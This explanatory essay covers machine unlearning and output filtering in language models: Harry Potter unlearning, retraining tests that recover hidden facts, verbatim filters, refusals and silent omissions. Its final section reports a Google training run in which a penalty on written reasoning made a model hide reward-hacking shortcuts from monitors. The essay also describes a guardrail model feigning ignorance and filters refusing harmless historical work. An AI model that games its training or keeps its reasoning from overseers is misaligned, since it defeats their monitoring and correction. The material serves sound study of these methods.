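Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Ron" scores 8 in step 2 and 10 from the second copy, while "Sarah" scores 6 and 5. Ron's score rose by 2, so it is cut to 8 − 5 × 2, or −2, while Sarah's did not rise and stays at 6. The model therefore learns that Harry's friend is called Sarah.

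The dictionary resembles Domenico Gerosolomitano's 1596 manual for censors of Hebrew books, which listed when to write *akum* in place of "gentile". But readers of a censored Hebrew book saw only the new word, while Llama 2 was still given the original terms and trained to predict different words after them. The aim was to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" without erasing the name.

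Replacing words by rule also caused a familiar problem. Applied literally, the method trained the model on scenes in which Harry walks up to someone and says that his name is Jon. The model then began to contradict itself, so the researchers had to stop training it on later appearances of a replaced name within a passage.

The method worked by its developers' own measures. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22 percent to zero. The altered model wrote that Harry's two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon", and that Ron and Hermione went "to the park to play some basketball". Its score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007 on 300 prompts based on passages from them. Its average on seven general tests fell only from 61.9 to 60.5 percent. The final training took one or two chip-hours, compared with 184,000 for the original pretraining.

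Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model listed Hogwarts but placed it in the "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. They released the model and invited other people to look for more leaks.

### What later tests found

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, found Harry Potter in the model's answers almost at once, when he had not read the whole paper and was only checking that his software worked. In ten answers, the model named Harry Potter twice and came close twice more, for example with a villain called "Voldemar Grunther". When asked about a man in the news whose name, Harry Potter, made his life difficult, the model correctly explained the problem and named Rowling. Shostack did not count this answer among the ten.

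His test is tiny, and he did not put the same questions to the original model. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) was more thorough. The unlearning held up well on a familiarity test like Eldan and Russinovich's, but the altered model answered Harry Potter questions about as well as the original did. It had also lost knowledge of related subjects that the unlearning was not meant to remove.

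These results are consistent if the training mostly changed how the model continues a story. The model will then continue unfinished sentences from the books with a basketball game, but may still answer correctly when asked what a Muggle is.

An answer may also credit the wrong author. One of Shostack's two explicit answers defined "muggle" correctly but credited the books to Terry Pratchett, and the other credited them to a Michael Scott. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) gives three more examples from the same model. In one answer, *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* is a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty, in another Rowling did not write the series, and in a third no such series exists. Unlearning took credit from Rowling here, much as deletions made for security took some of the credit for the hydrogen bomb from Stanislaw Ulam. This is an awkward result for a method meant partly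 to deal with copyright, since an author who objects to copying probably would not want the model to credit the books to someone else.

Unlike the Basel Talmud, the altered model gives contradictory answers, which might warn a user who asks more than once.

Eldan and Russinovich expected other subjects to be harder to remove than the novels, which are full of invented names that a dictionary can list. A textbook has fewer unique terms and consists largely of ideas.

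### Removed or only hidden

A model that doesn't answer a question may have lost the fact or may only have stopped stating it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in a way that distinguishes the two. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but if it had been founded in 1949, the model would have learned that date instead. If unlearning removes the date, the weights should afterwards give no clue to which date the model had learned, which in information-theoretic terms means that the weights and the answer share zero bits of information.

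Nobody can check this directly, so they designed a test around facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century:

1. They made a model unlearn a whole set of such facts.
2. They trained it again on 628 of them.
3. They tested it on 157 others, which it had not seen since the unlearning.

The extra training can't bring back the other facts if they are gone, so if they do come back, they were in the model all along. This is like washing the censor's ink off one page of a book and finding that the next page has cleared too.

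Deeb and Roger tried three methods on Llama 3, a later Meta model. One combined reversed training on the unwanted facts with normal training on other text, one scrambled the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject, and one trained the model on wrong answers. They considered versions that lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on knowledge they were supposed to keep. After each method, the model could still recover at least 88 percent of its earlier accuracy on facts it had learned in pretraining.

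That figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. Each question had four possible answers, so a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score about 25 percent. If the original model scored 70 percent, that would count as a recovery of 36 percent. Counting only accuracy above guessing would lower the recovery from 88 percent to about 81 percent, which still means most of the knowledge was there.

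In one test, researchers strengthened the unlearning until the model's accuracy on knowledge it should have kept fell to the level of guessing. Retraining still brought back much of the knowledge they had tried to remove.

The exception was a set of random birthdays for invented people, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly before making it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the model had less than 35 percent of its accuracy on these birthdays after retraining. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at best 31 percent accuracy after the same retraining, so little of the information can have remained. Deeb and Roger suspect that late training makes only shallow changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, researchers who remove invented facts they have just taught a model will get better results than developers trying to remove something it learned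 in pretraining.

They also checked that their test could find facts they knew were hidden. They taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining raised it to 83 percent.

The test can show that knowledge remains but cannot prove that it is gone, because a removal method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. The test also works only for facts that reveal nothing about one another, and a skill such as programming doesn't divide into pieces like that. Peter Galison saw the same difficulty in lists of nuclear secrets. Deeb and Roger accept that hiding knowledge may be enough for some purposes, for instance when a company keeps its model on its own computers and customers cannot retrain it.

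### Newer unlearning methods

Methods have multiplied since then, but the basic difficulty remains. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of thirteen unlearning methods for AI agents, divides current methods into two families:

| | Methods that change the weights | Methods that intervene while the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| How they work | More training, for example to answer "I don't know" | Altering the input, the internal activity or the written reasoning |
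| General ability | May suffer badly | Stays intact |
| Main weakness | They take the model's answers to test questions as proof of what it still knows | The knowledge may still be in the model |

Neither family of methods reliably removes the chosen knowledge while leaving everything else intact. To and Le (2025) found in *Harry Potter is Still Here!* that even models considered to have successfully unlearned the novels could reveal distinctive details from them.

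A successful test result can also come from a model that has unlearned nothing. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) put simple guardrails, such as a filter with a fixed reply, around existing models and scored them as if they had been through unlearning. One model was given a sentence about Hermione's time-travel device with a word missing. It replied that it had never heard of such a thing, and added stage directions in which it blinked innocently. This reply counted as correct, because a test that checks only whether the model supplies the missing word can't distinguish it from forgetting.

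### Filters that block exact copies

Even if the knowledge stays in the model, a developer can stop some of it from reaching the user. A common concern is that a model will reproduce text from its corpus, such as a page of a novel or someone's private details. The simplest filter compares what the model is writing with the corpus, much as an editor collates two copies of a text, and blocks any long run of words that appears in both.

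*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter of this kind that blocked every exact copy above a set length. The model still leaked its training text by producing copies with small changes.

Thomas Bowdler's Shakespeare shows why it is hard to choose how many matching words in a row a filter should block. In *Romeo and Juliet* he changed "the bawdy hand of the dial is now upon the prick of noon" to "the hand of the dial is now upon the point of noon". The longest run the two lines share is eight words, "hand of the dial is now upon the". A filter that blocked runs of ten would let Bowdler's line through, although anyone who knows the play would recognise it. Lowering the limit to four would catch the line but also block many ordinary sentences, because phrases such as "at the end of" are so common.

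*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) later measured how often models reproduced the events and characters of novels as well as the wording. Methods applied while a model generates text mainly reduced the copying of wording. That may be enough for copyright, since the law usually protects wording more strongly than ideas, but it is not enough for privacy, because a rephrased sentence can still reveal a home address.

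### Answers that stop partway

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped with an error message when it reached the name. Users then found several other names that had the same effect. One belonged to an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over a false statement about him. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it soon restored the name.

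Few of these users were probably interested in David Mayer beforehand, but the abrupt stop made them curious about the name. This looks like a clear Streisand effect, though nobody measured it as carefully as Hobbs and Roberts measured the response to China's block on Instagram. The filter also matched only the name, so it blocked answers about everyone called David Mayer. Users could work out part of OpenAI's unpublished list of blocked names by trying one name after another, much as Oxford's librarians used the Church's Index to find Protestant books.

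Filters can interrupt scholarship too. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson report in *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’* that Google's Gemini Advanced stopped midway through digitising a Nazi German document and displayed a message that it was unable to complete the task. They give the case one sentence, so it is unclear whether a safety filter or an ordinary fault was responsible. The user could not tell either, because "unable to complete" could mean a forbidden subject, a smudged page or a busy server. By contrast, an American agency that withholds part of a record must normally give its legal ground.

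They also describe researchers who wanted a poster for a genocide studies conference. An AI system flagged the word "genocide" as inappropriate and suggested "G Studies". This resembles the replacement of "Greek" in the Warsaw Talmud, but the researchers could see the suggested change and reject it.

### Visible refusals and silent omissions

A chatbot can also leave something out of an answer that looks complete. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which was found in February 2025 to have an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI, which Musk founded, quickly withdrew the instruction and blamed an employee. Until then, someone who asked Grok about misinformation could have received a fluent answer with no sign that it left out some of the evidence.

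The costs to the user are very different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian asks a model to transcribe 1,000 letters, and it balks at 20 of them:

- If it refuses those 20, the historian loses some time and transcribes them by hand.
- If it silently drops a sentence from each, the historian has to compare all 1,000 transcriptions with the originals to find the damage. Checking a random 50 would miss every one of the 20 more than a third of the time.

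The second historian may also publish the faulty text, and readers without access to the letters will have no reason to doubt it. For anyone who needs an accurate record, a faulty text is therefore much worse than a visible refusal. But a refusal still does real damage when the request is harmless and urgent, such as a question about a dangerous combination of medicines.

A refusal can also give away what it is meant to withhold. Shostack asked GPT-4 to act like a model that had forgotten Harry Potter and then asked about "he who shall not be named". It replied that it could not provide information on this character "as it pertains to the Harry Potter series", naming the series it was supposed to have forgotten. When he told it not to mention the forgetting, it became vague and revealed nothing. A developer who wants to keep a fact secret therefore has a reason to prefer a model that doesn't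 mention what was removed, even though it serves other users worse.

Outsiders can count refusals, as Havranek counted the crosses in Japanese magazines. In Pan and Xu's *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, the models from China refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers when they did reply. The errors are more troubling than the refusals, because a user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. Inaccurate and short answers are also harder to interpret. A false answer could come from deliberate training, a censored corpus or ignorance, and a short one might just be concise.

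Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson make a related complaint about Western companies, arguing that nobody knows how much historical material their filters suppress, whereas the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek is at least open about its censorship. They want developers to publish their filtering criteria and let verified researchers override the filters. The comparison is rather generous to DeepSeek, since a model that visibly refuses one question may still slant its answer to the next. Their proposals would help with refusals that users can see, but finding silent omissions would take something more, such as a log of what the filter changed.

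### Why developers use output filters

Despite these failures, developers have good reason to filter answers, because a filter is quick to change. OpenAI restored the name "David Mayer" within days, whereas a developer that finds an error in its corpus filter has to retrain the model or live with the result.

A company can also set different filter rules for different users. It can let a historian transcribe Nazi documents, or a hospital ask about poisons, while applying stricter rules to anonymous accounts. The drawback is that somebody has to decide who qualifies, as with the Church's permits for doctors.

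The methods also work together. If a model trained on filtered data finds a dangerous paper through a search tool, a filter on its answers can still catch what it writes using the paper. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers measures in training, safeguards that act while the model is answering, monitoring of accounts after release, and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. One of these measures may have a fault that the others don't share.

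None of this applies to an open-weight model once people run it themselves.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers check it, usually with other software, for signs of misbehavior. One thing they look for is reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For instance, a model asked to repair a program might just make it print the results that the test expects.

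Google accidentally found out what happens when training expurgates this record. It discussed the episode in October 2026, when it published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and the longer safety report. In a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, a penalty for shortcuts was also affecting what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the report:

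| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were 126 at the end. The number that the model left out of its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The much larger drop in words about hacking suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

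In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but weaker evidence that it caused more shortcuts, because models often find more shortcuts as training goes on and the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote. It was also a single small run. Cheng notes that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the effect may be smaller in other companies' models.

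Google's model changed its own text in response to a penalty, as the Japanese magazine *Bungei Shunjū* did after its 1929 ban, but the model's conduct did not improve. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Rathi and Radford hope that monitoring software could catch a filtered model by its lengthy reasoning, but that depends on the model continuing to disclose what it is doing there. Software that relied only on the reasoning of Google's model would have missed about one in nine of its shortcuts at the start of training and more than one in three at the end.
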